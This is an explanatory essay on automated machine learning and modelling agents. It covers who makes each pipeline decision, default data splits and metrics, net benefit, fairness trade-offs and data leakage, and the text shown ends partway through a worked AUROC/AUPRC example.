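# Automated machine learning and automated deep learning: what they take over from people, what goes wrong, and how to oversee them

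## What automated machine learning takes over from people

Machine learning is a way of building software that makes predictions. An analyst gives a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program fits a mathematical function, the model, that links the facts of each case to its outcome. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Computers have always done the fitting, but for a long time people did almost everything else by hand: deciding what to predict, collecting and cleaning the records, picking a type of model and its settings, and checking whether the model's predictions were reliable. The full sequence from raw data to a working model is called the pipeline.

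Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes the steps of a pipeline by searching for the combination with the best score. Automated deep learning (AutoDL) does this for deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple connected units, and also designs the network itself. AutoDL became famous for network design, but Dong, Kedziora and colleagues argue in *Automated Deep Learning* (2024) that the field covers far more, from formulating the problem to maintaining the model in use. Since about 2023, developers have also built modelling agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise pipeline code by themselves.

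### A pipeline built by hand

Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom died, and wants early warning of future deaths. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of work as a long back-and-forth between a domain expert, here a doctor, who knows little about machine learning, and a data scientist who knows little about medicine.

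People begin by defining the task. "Warn us about patients in danger" is too vague for a computer to predict. Someone has to decide whether the outcome is death in hospital or death within 30 days, and whether the prediction is due at admission or every morning. Karmaker and colleagues break a prediction task into an outcome, the window of time in which it may occur, and the lead, which is how far ahead the prediction must come. These choices depend on how the prediction will be used, because a forecast one hour before death might score very well but come too late to help.

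The data scientist then joins databases, attaches the outcome to each patient and decides how to handle missing values. A blood test may be missing because a nurse forgot it or because the doctor saw no reason to order it, and the patients in those two cases are very different. More importantly, the data scientist must judge whether these 1,000 people resemble those the model will be used on later, which also determines how to divide them for testing.

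A model's inputs are called features, and making good ones takes knowledge of the subject. Karmaker and colleagues give the example of a wind-energy company whose turbines produce sensor readings that only its own engineers can interpret. In the hospital, a data scientist would use the latest creatinine level, but a doctor might suggest using its rise over the past day, which is a sign of failing kidneys.

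The analyst chooses a model only after these steps. Each type of model has hyperparameters, which are settings the analyst fixes before training. Examples are the depth of a decision tree and the learning rate, which controls how much a neural network changes at each training step. The choice of model depends partly on the technical question of how complicated a model 20 deaths can support, and partly on the non-technical question of whether the doctors need to be able to follow how the model reaches its predictions.

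During evaluation, people decide which mistakes matter most and treat results that look too good with suspicion. Before release, someone explains the findings to the people who will act on them, which Karmaker and colleagues call arguably a data scientist's most important job. Someone also decides whether to use the model at all. After release, data scientists and engineers watch for changes in the patients or the records that make the model's predictions less accurate.

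### Data for learning, choosing and testing

A model can memorise the cases it learned from, so a good score on those cases means little. The data scientist therefore divides the patients into three groups: a training set, a validation set and a test set. The data scientist fits the models on the training set, compares candidates with different hyperparameters on the validation set, and picks the one that scores best there. The data scientist uses the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new patients. This separate test is necessary because the best-scoring candidate has usually had some luck, and is likely to have had more the more candidates there were.

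According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, a guide to the company's AutoML service for data in rows and columns, the service by default randomly assigns 80% of the data to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. For the hospital, that puts 100 patients in the test set, with an average of two deaths among them. About 12% of such splits would leave no deaths in the test set, and more than a fifth would leave at least one of the validation and test sets without any. The service does not balance outcomes across the sets, and Google warns that a rare class can be missing from one of them. It recommends the default for data that are stable over time, fairly balanced and similar to the data the model will be used on. For other data, it advises splitting by date or by site. In its example of a split by site, the model is tested on shops that were not in its training data.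 After testing, the service trains a final model on all the data, including the test set. Customers use this final model, but the reported score comes from the similar model that was tested earlier.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. In the usual version, *k*-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into *k* equal parts and fits the model *k* times, each time leaving out one part and scoring the model on it. The analyst then averages the *k* scores (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012, *Auto-WEKA*). If the hospital keeps 100 patients for the final test and sets *k* to 5, each part holds 180 patients, and each of the 18 or so deaths among the remaining patients counts once towards the score.

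### Scores for a rare outcome

Most models give each patient a risk between 0 and 1, and someone has to pick the threshold above which doctors act. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare, because if 2% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 98% of the time.

Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy. Suppose a hypothetical model ranks 40 survivors as the patients in most danger, then all 20 who died, then the other 940 survivors. If it raises an alarm for the 50 patients with the highest risk, 10 of them are patients who died. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Recall, the share of deaths that the alarms catch, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Accuracy is 95%, which is worse than that of the model that never raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold to include 60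 patients increases recall to 100% and precision to 33%, while raising it to include only 40 reduces both to zero.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died ranks above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The hospital's 20 patients who died and 980 survivors form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. Each patient who died ranks above 940 survivors, so 20 × 940 = 18,800 pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 18,800 / 19,600, or 0.96.

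AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, record the precision at each death, and average those values. For the same model, AUPRC is 0.20, compared with roughly 0.02 for a random ranking. If a better model ranked only 10 survivors above the deaths, AUROC would rise from 0.96 to 0.99, while AUPRC would more than double to 0.47. When outcomes are rare, AUROC can change very little even if the practical difference between models is large.

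Both scores depend only on the order of the patients. They don't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will die. If the first model gave its top 60 patients an average risk of 90%, it would be badly calibrated, because only 20 of them die. Its AUROC would still be 0.96. A model that gives everyone a risk of 2% is well calibrated on these patients as a group, but it doesn't distinguish those who die from those who survive.

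### From Auto-WEKA to modelling agents

Early AutoML took over choosing and tuning models. WEKA, a free software package, offered 39 classification methods, most with hyperparameters. Thornton and colleagues observed that many users picked a method by reputation or intuitive appeal, or left its settings at their defaults. Their program, Auto-WEKA, treated the choice of method as another hyperparameter and searched for the combination with the lowest cross-validated error. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than standard selection and tuning methods. Dong and colleagues date modern AutoML from Auto-WEKA's release in 2013. In 2015, Auto-sklearn applied the same idea to scikit-learn, a popular Python library.

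Next, in November 2016, two papers showed that a search program could design neural networks about as good as the best human designs of the day. One of the papers called this neural architecture search, and from 2017 it grew into a field of its own. In January 2018 Google introduced *Cloud AutoML*, a drag-and-drop service that built image-recognition models for firms with little expertise. Google promised a simple model within minutes and a finished one in as little as a day. One early user, the Zoological Society of London, wanted to use it to label the animals in millions of camera-trap photographs, which its staff had been doing by hand.

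Researchers have tried to automate most other parts of deep learning. Dong and colleagues review programs that generate extra training data, shrink a network to fit a phone, or choose the hardware along with the network. Even a small step can require judgement. Rotating images is a standard way to enlarge a training set, but a handwritten 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and a person who knows what the digits are for sees the problem at once. Dong and colleagues found no major literature on the first step of the pipeline, turning a human goal into a learning task, and they suspect that this may be the last obstacle to full automation.

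Language models have since replaced some of the older products. Google Cloud shut down AutoML for text in June 2025 and for video in July 2025, and sent customers to its Gemini models. Google Cloud still offers code-free AutoML for images and tables (*Train and use your own models*). The change has been faster in research. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) describes agent-based systems as rare before 2023 and much more common by 2025.

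The technical difference between an agent and older AutoML affects what can go wrong. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, says that traditional AutoML searches over models, pipelines and hyperparameters that people have laid out in advance, while language models can also reason about meaning and write executable code. An agent can invent a feature or change how its user set the test patients aside, which Auto-WEKA could not do. It may also know from the column name what creatinine is.

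### Who makes each decision

Researchers have proposed two scales for how automated a tool is. Karmaker and colleagues count the steps it covers, from Level 0, where people program everything themselves, to Level 6, where software also formulates the task and recommends what to do with the results. They put Auto-WEKA at Level 3, and in 2020 they could not name a system at Level 6. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) instead considers who makes the final decision within a step. At its Level 2, the system suggests and a person approves or changes the suggestion. At Level 4, the system decides and acts without human involvement. A tool can rank higher on one scale than on the other. For example, an agent that runs the whole pipeline but waits for approval at every stage ranks high on the first and in the middle of the second.

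| Decision | Built by hand | Classic AutoML | Code-free AutoDL platform | Modelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to predict, and for what use | Domain expert and data scientist | Domain expert and data scientist | User | User states a goal; agent may turn it into a task |
| Which records to use and how to label them | Data scientist, with the expert | Data scientist, with the expert | User | User supplies files; agent cleans and joins them |
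| How to split the data | Data scientist | Data scientist sets the test data aside; software makes the validation folds | Platform, at random, unless the user steps in | Agent, unless the user fixes the split |
| Features | Data scientist and expert | People make them; software may select among them | Largely the network, during training | Agent |
| Type of model or network | Data scientist | Software, from a fixed list | Platform | Agent |
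| Hyperparameters | Data scientist, by trial | Software | Platform | Agent, sometimes through an AutoML tool |
| Score to optimise | Data scientist | Data scientist, or a default | Platform default; for tables the user can change it | User, or agent if the user says nothing |
| Threshold and release | Expert, data scientist and managers | Expert, data scientist and managers | User | Usually the user |
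| Monitoring | Data scientists and engineers | Data scientists and engineers | User | Usually the user; few agents cover it |

Many of the choices in the column for code-free platforms are made by default. Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* describes the same default for images as for tables, a random 80/10/10 split. For tables with a yes-or-no outcome, Google Cloud's service maximises AUROC on the validation set unless the user sets another objective. A hospital that accepted the defaults would therefore have chosen, without discussion, AUROC, which barely differed between the two models above.

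The agent column describes what agents can do, but they cover some stages of the work better than others. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 agents in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most handle data exploration and model building but do little for business understanding, deployment and monitoring. They cite a benchmark on which an agent recovered about 60% of the expected insights when its goal was specific and about 40% when the goal was vague, as real requests from a hospital or a bank tend to be at first.

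### The errors that go and the checks that go with them

There is a good case that people do the automated steps badly. Thornton and colleagues described users who relied on reputation and default settings, and beat the standard methods by searching systematically. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, call designing networks by hand time-consuming and error-prone. An analyst who tries 30 settings over a week and keeps the best is also running a search, but with poorer records than an automated system. Dong and colleagues add that automation improves consistency and lets people without specialist training use machine learning.

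But the person who did the tedious work was also looking at the data. The hospital's records might, for example, include a discharge code that clerks enter after a death. A data scientist building features by hand would probably ask what the code means and remove it. An automated search for the best validation score will keep it, because no other column predicts death so well. The validation scores will be excellent, but the model will do worse on living patients, whose records don't contain the code.

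On a code-free platform, the instructions still include this check, but someone else has to do it. Google Cloud's *Introduction to tabular data* tells users to make sure they know what each column means and to review any that correlate strongly with the outcome. The guide's example user works in the marketing department of an online shop. The guide also recommends at least 50 rows per feature for classification, which would allow the hospital 20 features for its 1,000 patients. A statistician would object that this leaves only one death per feature, because the rule doesn't account for how rare the outcome is.

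*Fits and Starts* (2021) found that companies using AutoML still put considerable labour into preparing data, governing and deploying models, and explaining results to those affected, and that regulation and company practice both called for human oversight throughout. Agents automate more of this work, but their developers have mostly judged them by the final score. Du and colleagues reviewed 23 agent-based systems and found that all the reports gave performance on the end task, only one examined fairness, and none systematically measured whether the decisions along the way were sound. The review is not exhaustive, and Du and colleagues are proposing their own evaluation tool to fill the gap, but Rahman and colleagues found something similar in their larger sample, where over 90% of agents had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety.

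A competition gives more direct evidence of what people add. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, gave 17 prediction problems from six industries to 29 teams (80 people), who could use any AI tools. Three agents working without people would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. From the teams' code and reports, Luo and colleagues concluded that people had contributed by working out why a model was failing, building knowledge of the industry into features, and choosing models likely to stay accurate on new data. The comparison favoured the people, because they had ten days while the agents had ten minutes per problem, and because the organisers had built the data so that generic methods would do poorly. Even so, several teams that began with autonomous agents abandoned them and went back to directing the work themselves.

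## Choosing what the search should optimise

An automated search keeps whichever candidate gets the best score, so its result is only as useful as the score. Before choosing a score, people must decide which outcome to predict, at what moment and for whom, and how serious each kind of error is. Past records can inform these decisions, but they also depend on how people intend to use the predictions.

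According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, the first thing to ask about a prediction tool is which decision it changes. In the hospital example, a warning might bring a doctor to the bedside within minutes, or it might prompt a talk with the family about end-of-life care. Each use needs its own outcome to predict and its own lead time. The tool can also use only the data available when it makes the prediction, so a morning forecast can't include an afternoon blood test.

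The recorded outcome may differ from the one people care about. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, give the example of models that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers sometimes train them on arrest records, which cover only some crimes and may reflect biased policing. A search can find models that predict arrests better without predicting crime better, and no validation score on those records will reveal the difference. Even the choice of project is a value judgement. A city could use machine learning to look for welfare fraud, or to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied.

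How to weigh one kind of error against another is also a matter of judgement. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that the usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting up to one and a half. A search program cannot work out from tumour records which of these clinicians is right.

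### What the defaults decide

If nobody makes these decisions, the software uses its defaults. The tutorial for AutoGluon, a free AutoML library, builds a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The user names the column to predict. Because the column has two values, AutoGluon treats the task as a yes-or-no problem. It arbitrarily picks one value as the positive class, splits the data at random and chooses accuracy as the score. The finished model classifies 84% of the people in the test set correctly, but it finds only 56% of those who earn more than $50,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the model's purpose, which the tutorial doesn't specify, though it does advise users who know which metric matters to set it themselves.

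Another product would have used a different metric by default. Google Cloud's default for such problems is AUROC. Amazon's Autopilot service uses F1, according to AWS's *AutoMLJobObjective*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts true positives (correct alarms), FP false positives (false alarms) and FN false negatives (missed cases). Amazon's hosted version of AutoGluon uses AUROC instead, according to AWS's *AutoGluon-Tabular hyperparameters*. Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics* gives accuracy as the default. A hospital's choice of cloud provider could therefore change which model it ends up with.

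Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy treats every error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would make a wrongful imprisonment as bad as a wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

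### Net benefit

Net benefit is a score with the cost of errors built in. Someone first names *p*, the lowest risk at which they would act. For *n* patients, the net benefit is then

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the last factor works like an exchange rate. If doctors would act at a risk of 5%, the rate is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one correct alarm.

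Suppose a model flags 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients and catches 15 of the 20 deaths. Its net benefit is 15/1,000 − (85/1,000) × 1/19, or about 0.0105, which is equivalent to catching 10.5 deaths per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone would catch all 20 deaths but cause 980 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −0.032, which is worse than the score of 0 for treating no one. The table also includes a more cautious model, which flags only 10 patients and catches six deaths.

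| Strategy | Patients flagged | Deaths caught | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious model | 10 | 6 | 98.2% | 0.40 | 0.0058 |
| Sensitive model | 100 | 15 | 91.0% | 0.25 | 0.0105 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.04 | −0.0316 |

A search that maximised accuracy or F1 would pick the cautious model. The sensitive model catches nine more deaths but raises 81 more false alarms, which is nine false alarms for each extra death caught. Doctors who would act at a 5% risk accept up to 19, so the sensitive model is clearly better for them. The two models have equal net benefit at *p* = 10%. Accuracy ranks models in the same order as net benefit at *p* = 50%, where one false alarm counts as much as one death caught.

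Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, give a similar example with four hypothetical cancer tests. In 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have cancer, F1 ranks a test that misses 800 of the cancers highest and one that misses 20 lowest. Doctors willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer should prefer the test that misses 20.

The threshold can come from the treatment's known benefits and harms. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. At a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so *p* is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, *p* would be 5%. When doctors disagree about the threshold, analysts can draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, and check whether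 one model is best across the whole range. Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody can act on a model's predictions without at least a rough threshold.

Net benefit suits a hospital that can respond to every alarm. A hospital with only 50 monitored beds needs the right patients ranked in the top 50. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall among the top patients when the number of places is fixed, and AUROC, Google's default, when it varies. Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC against the common criticism that it misleads when outcomes are rare. They argue that it measures how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it, and was never meant to measure usefulness. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot and net benefit.

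A search that optimises net benefit could easily favour a model because it happened to catch one more death. In the hospital's five-fold cross-validation, each part holds 180 patients, so catching one more death raises that part's net benefit by 1/180, or 0.0056, which is more than half the sensitive model's entire net benefit. It is probably safer to search with a score that uses the full predicted probabilities, such as log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and then compare the leading models by net benefit. Flores and colleagues show that log loss averages the loss from errors over all possible thresholds, and they offer a version limited to the plausible ones. AutoGluon accepts user-written metrics, so a hospital with a programmer could use any of these scores.

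### Searches with several objectives

Users often want a model to be fast, simple or fair as well as accurate, and a search can track several objectives at once. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates.

Suppose a search for a bank produces four models, and the bank cares about errors and about the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants:

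| Model | Error rate | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12 points |
| B | 12% | 6 points |
| C | 13% | 7 points |
| D | 15% | 3 points |

B dominates C, so the bank can discard C. The other three form the Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding how many extra errors a smaller gap is worth. The bank could have the software choose by a weighted sum of the two columns, but the result would depend on the weights. A weight of 80% on errors selects A, 60% selects B and 40% selects D. The bank could instead set a limit on the gap, but the result would still depend on the limit, since 5 points selects D and 6 points selects B.

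Weerts and colleagues prefer to show users the whole Pareto front. Users can then see what they give up with each choice and switch to another model if the requirements change, whereas they may have to rerun a search that used a fixed limit. The front is only an estimate, though, and a model that lies on it for the validation data may not lie on it for new applicants.

The weighted approach is still in use. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, combined performance and fairness into one score for a search over whole pipelines. Compared with searching for performance alone, predictive power fell by 9.4% and average fairness improved by 14.5% across three datasets. They put 80% of the weight on performance because it gave the best trade-off in preliminary experiments, but judging which trade-off is best requires a view of how much fairness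 is worth. A model that turns everyone down treats all groups equally, so to keep the search from rewarding such models, they included the share of positive cases that the model finds in the performance score.

### Whether software can automate fairness

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated, partly because measures of it conflict. Two of the most common are demographic parity and equalised odds. A lender satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group. It satisfies equalised odds if people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and the same is true among people who would default.

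If 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30 of 100 in a second group would, a perfect model approves exactly those 90 people. It satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default. But it violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 30%. To approve 45 people in each group, a bank would have to refuse 15 good borrowers in the first group and lend to 15 people in the second who would default. This would violate equalised odds, because good borrowers would have a 75% chance of approval in the first group and a 100% chance in the second. When repayment rates differ, a model can satisfy both measures only by approving good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless for lending.

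Which measure is better depends on why the repayment rates differ. Equalised odds relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so if the records wrongly count some people in the second group as defaulters, it preserves the mistake. If the records are right, demographic parity leads the bank to make 15 loans that go bad, which may hurt the borrowers the bank meant to help. The bank can't tell from the dataset alone whether the records are right.

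A model can also satisfy a measure in a way that helps nobody. Weerts and colleagues note that software could equalise false positive rates by making more mistakes about the better-off group. An employer could raise the share of women it interviews by inviting the least qualified ones. They think a search is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but subtler versions are hard to detect.

Small groups make fairness measurements noisy. Simões and Correia measured fairness across every combination of the sensitive attributes, which in their income data were age, race and sex. The smallest combination made up about 0.1% of 48,842 people, or roughly 50, and only about ten would be in a validation set. Since the search tries to shrink the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, those ten people could determine which model it selects.

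Fairness-aware AutoML can still help once people have chosen the groups and the measure. Weerts and colleagues cite experiments in which tuning ordinary models under a fairness limit worked as well as, or better than, algorithms designed to be fair. Such a search works with many kinds of model and lets people compare trade-offs quickly. Future systems could also warn users about small groups or large differences in recorded outcomes. But the evidence is limited, because developers typically tested each system on only one to four datasets, many of them far removed from real decisions. Users may also trust the result too readily and overlook remedies outside the model. For example, a court worried about wrongly flagging people as likely to reoffend could send those flagged to community service instead of jail.

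### The case for human-centred AutoML

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the research field has optimised too narrow an objective. They list five goals for AutoML: predictive performance, speed, transparency, flexibility and ease of interaction. Most research has pursued the first two. But user studies they cite found that practitioners had other aims that their tools did not optimise, such as understanding the model. In one study, some participants went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high, because they couldn't interpret what the AutoML tools produced. Lindauer and colleagues want people to look at intermediate results and revise their goals during the search, since they often discover what they want only after seeing a model that lacks it. The review by Du and colleagues showed that developers of the newer agents still optimise too narrow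 an objective.

Involving people in the search takes time, which AutoML was supposed to save. Lindauer and colleagues accept this, but expect the combination of human knowledge and automated search to make up for it. People may also steer the search badly. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025), which Lindauer co-wrote, addresses this with a program called DynaBO. Users can suggest promising settings at any point during a search. The influence of each suggestion fades over time, and the program can reject a suggestion, or warn the user about it, if the results so far make it look poor. DynaBO outperformed earlier methods with both good and misleading suggestions. However, Fehring and colleagues generated the suggestions artificially from data, so the experiments don't show how well real users would do.

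*Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) presents a search method that follows users' suggestions more faithfully than two earlier methods, and *HyperSHAP* (2025) presents a way to explain the results of a hyperparameter search. These tools help people guide or understand a search whose objective someone has already fixed. Optuna, a search library that Lindauer and colleagues mention, by contrast helps users who can't write a formula for their objective. Since version 3.4, it has let them compare candidates and pick the ones they prefer, and it uses those choices to decide what to try next.

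## Preparing the data and keeping out information the model will not have

Before a search can start, someone has to build the table of past cases it will learn from. The most damaging mistake at this stage is leakage, which happens when training or evaluation uses information the model will not have in practice, or when the same cases appear in both the training and the test data. For example, a model meant to predict a patient's death will not have the discharge code that clerks enter afterwards.

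### How information leaks

Hospitals give each diagnosis a billing code, or ICD code, and finalise the codes only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. All three types of model reached an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that used much more of the record. The codes that most strongly predicted death included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. Doctors could not use these codes for early warning, because they record a decline that has already happened.

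Other late codes are harder to spot. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival. They also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used codes from that admission as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

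Leakage can also happen when one person has several rows in the table. If the hospital admitted someone three times, a random split will often put some of those admissions in the training set and others in the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the effect with four imaginary people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease. A model must tell the two groups apart by walking speed. The healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has never seen the slow healthy walker will take that person for a patient, and overall it will be right about half the time. But if the data contain ten recordings of each person and the analyst splits them at random, the model gets everyone right by recognising each person rather than the disease. For example, it has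 learned from other recordings that the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on phone-sensor recordings of up to 30 people doing six everyday activities. When they split the data by recording, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction, and almost half had split by recording. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the model will be used. A model that follows one person's illness over time can legitimately learn from that person's past, so the analyst should split by date.

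Selecting features on the full dataset is a subtler mistake, because every column may be legitimate. An analyst with thousands of columns keeps those that correlate best with the outcome, and only then starts cross-validation. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 molecules in 100 patients, and none of the molecules is related to the disease. By chance, their correlations with the outcome will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1, and the strongest will usually exceed 0.3. If the analyst picks that molecule using all 100 patients, the correlation is also present in the patients who later serve as test cases, so the model appears to work. If the analyst instead repeats the selection within each training part, the selected molecule's correlation in the left-out patients averages zero, and the model does no better than chance on average.

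Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) showed this with brain scans of young people in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. When they selected features inside cross-validation to predict attention problems, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.01, no better than chance. When they selected features on the full dataset, it was 0.48, which many researchers would publish. The leak raised the correlation much less for age, which the scans could predict without it, from 0.80 to 0.83.

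### How common leakage is, and how much it inflates scores

People made these mistakes long before software could make them automatically. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers that together identified 294 studies affected by leakage across 17 scientific fields. They sorted the errors into eight types, from having no test set at all to testing on a sample unlike the population the study makes claims about. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

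By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These counts don't measure the share of all studies that have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not start from a systematic sample. They call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The share seems high in some fields. One review of research on predicting court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

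Two benchmarks compare how much different mistakes inflate the score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons, each with and without one mistake, on eight datasets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 datasets. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points of 0.01.

| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns with the full dataset | −0.01 | Less than 0.5 either way |
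| Filling gaps with medians from the full dataset | −0.11 | Not reported separately |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | +1.52 | +0.4 to +2.4, depending on the type of model |
| Selecting features on the full dataset | +1.93 | Negligible for typical tables; +1.8 with more than one feature per ten rows |
| Target encoding on the full dataset | +2.42 | Not reported separately |
| Random split of data that change over time | Not tested | +2.3 |

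Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the people in it. If two patients share a postcode and one of them died, both get the value 0.5, and half of that value comes from the patient's own outcome. Sharma tested this with a random category that had no relation to the outcome. Target encoding raised AUROC by 5.87 points with about two rows per category and by 0.61 points with 50.

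Rescaling, which textbooks often use as their example of leakage, matters least. Roth found larger effects when analysts chose between models by their test scores, which is a fault of the search rather than the data. But neither benchmark covered columns recorded after the prediction time. The models that Ramadan and colleagues built from billing codes suggest that such columns can add far more than two points and can account for nearly all of a model's apparent skill.

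### LeakBench

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, tested whether automated systems pick such columns when nothing stops them. The task is to predict whether an adult patient will die during a hospital stay. The system under test chooses the features and the type of model, usually to maximise AUROC on validation data. A separate program then checks the result for leakage, and also for calibration, differences between hospitals, handling of unfamiliar cases and net benefit. Bao and colleagues used three sources of data:

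| Data | Admissions | Died | Prediction due | Variables that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records from several hospitals | Generated by code | About 8% | At admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later blood tests, procedures, length of stay |
| Summary pages of records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | At admission | Diagnoses not marked as present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

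Bao and colleagues know exactly which variables leak in the synthetic data because they wrote the program that generates it. They set the strength of the leak to match a separate study of real patients, in which leaking variables raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. The Chinese data originally covered 14 hospitals. Bao and colleagues left out two with implausibly low death rates, but their conclusions were the same with all 14 included.

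Their simplest system is a greedy search with no language model. It starts with no features and at each step adds the one that most improves the validation score. On the synthetic task, it selected every leaking variable in all ten runs, typically adding the first at the second or third step. It also selected leaking variables on MIMIC-IV and the Chinese data. Because this program can't misunderstand an instruction or intend to cheat, maximising the validation score is enough to explain the result.

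On MIMIC-IV, the leaking variables raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. Someone who checked only AUROC might have mistaken the effect of the leak for an ordinary improvement.

### Why AUROC barely moves

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived a pair of formulas that explain the difference. Take each patient who died and set the alarm threshold at that patient's predicted risk. Let FPR be the share of survivors above the threshold, and let F be the share of all patients above it. Then, averaging over the patients who died,

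AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of patients who survived) × average of (FPR / F)

AUROC and AUPRC are based on the same false alarms, but AUPRC divides them by the share of patients flagged. When few patients die, a model can rank a patient who died fairly high and still rank many survivors higher. Those survivors lower AUROC only slightly because they are a small share of all survivors, but they lower AUPRC a lot because they are most of the patients flagged.

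In the hospital with 1,000 patients and 20 deaths, suppose a model without leakage ranks 100 survivors first, then all 20 patients who died, then the other 880 survivors. Each death has 100 of the 980 survivors above it, so the AUROC is about 0.10 below a perfect score. In the AUPRC calculation, the highest-ranked death loses 0.99 out of a possible 1, because 100 of the first 101 patients are false alarms. Now suppose a leaking column moves ten of the deaths to the very top.

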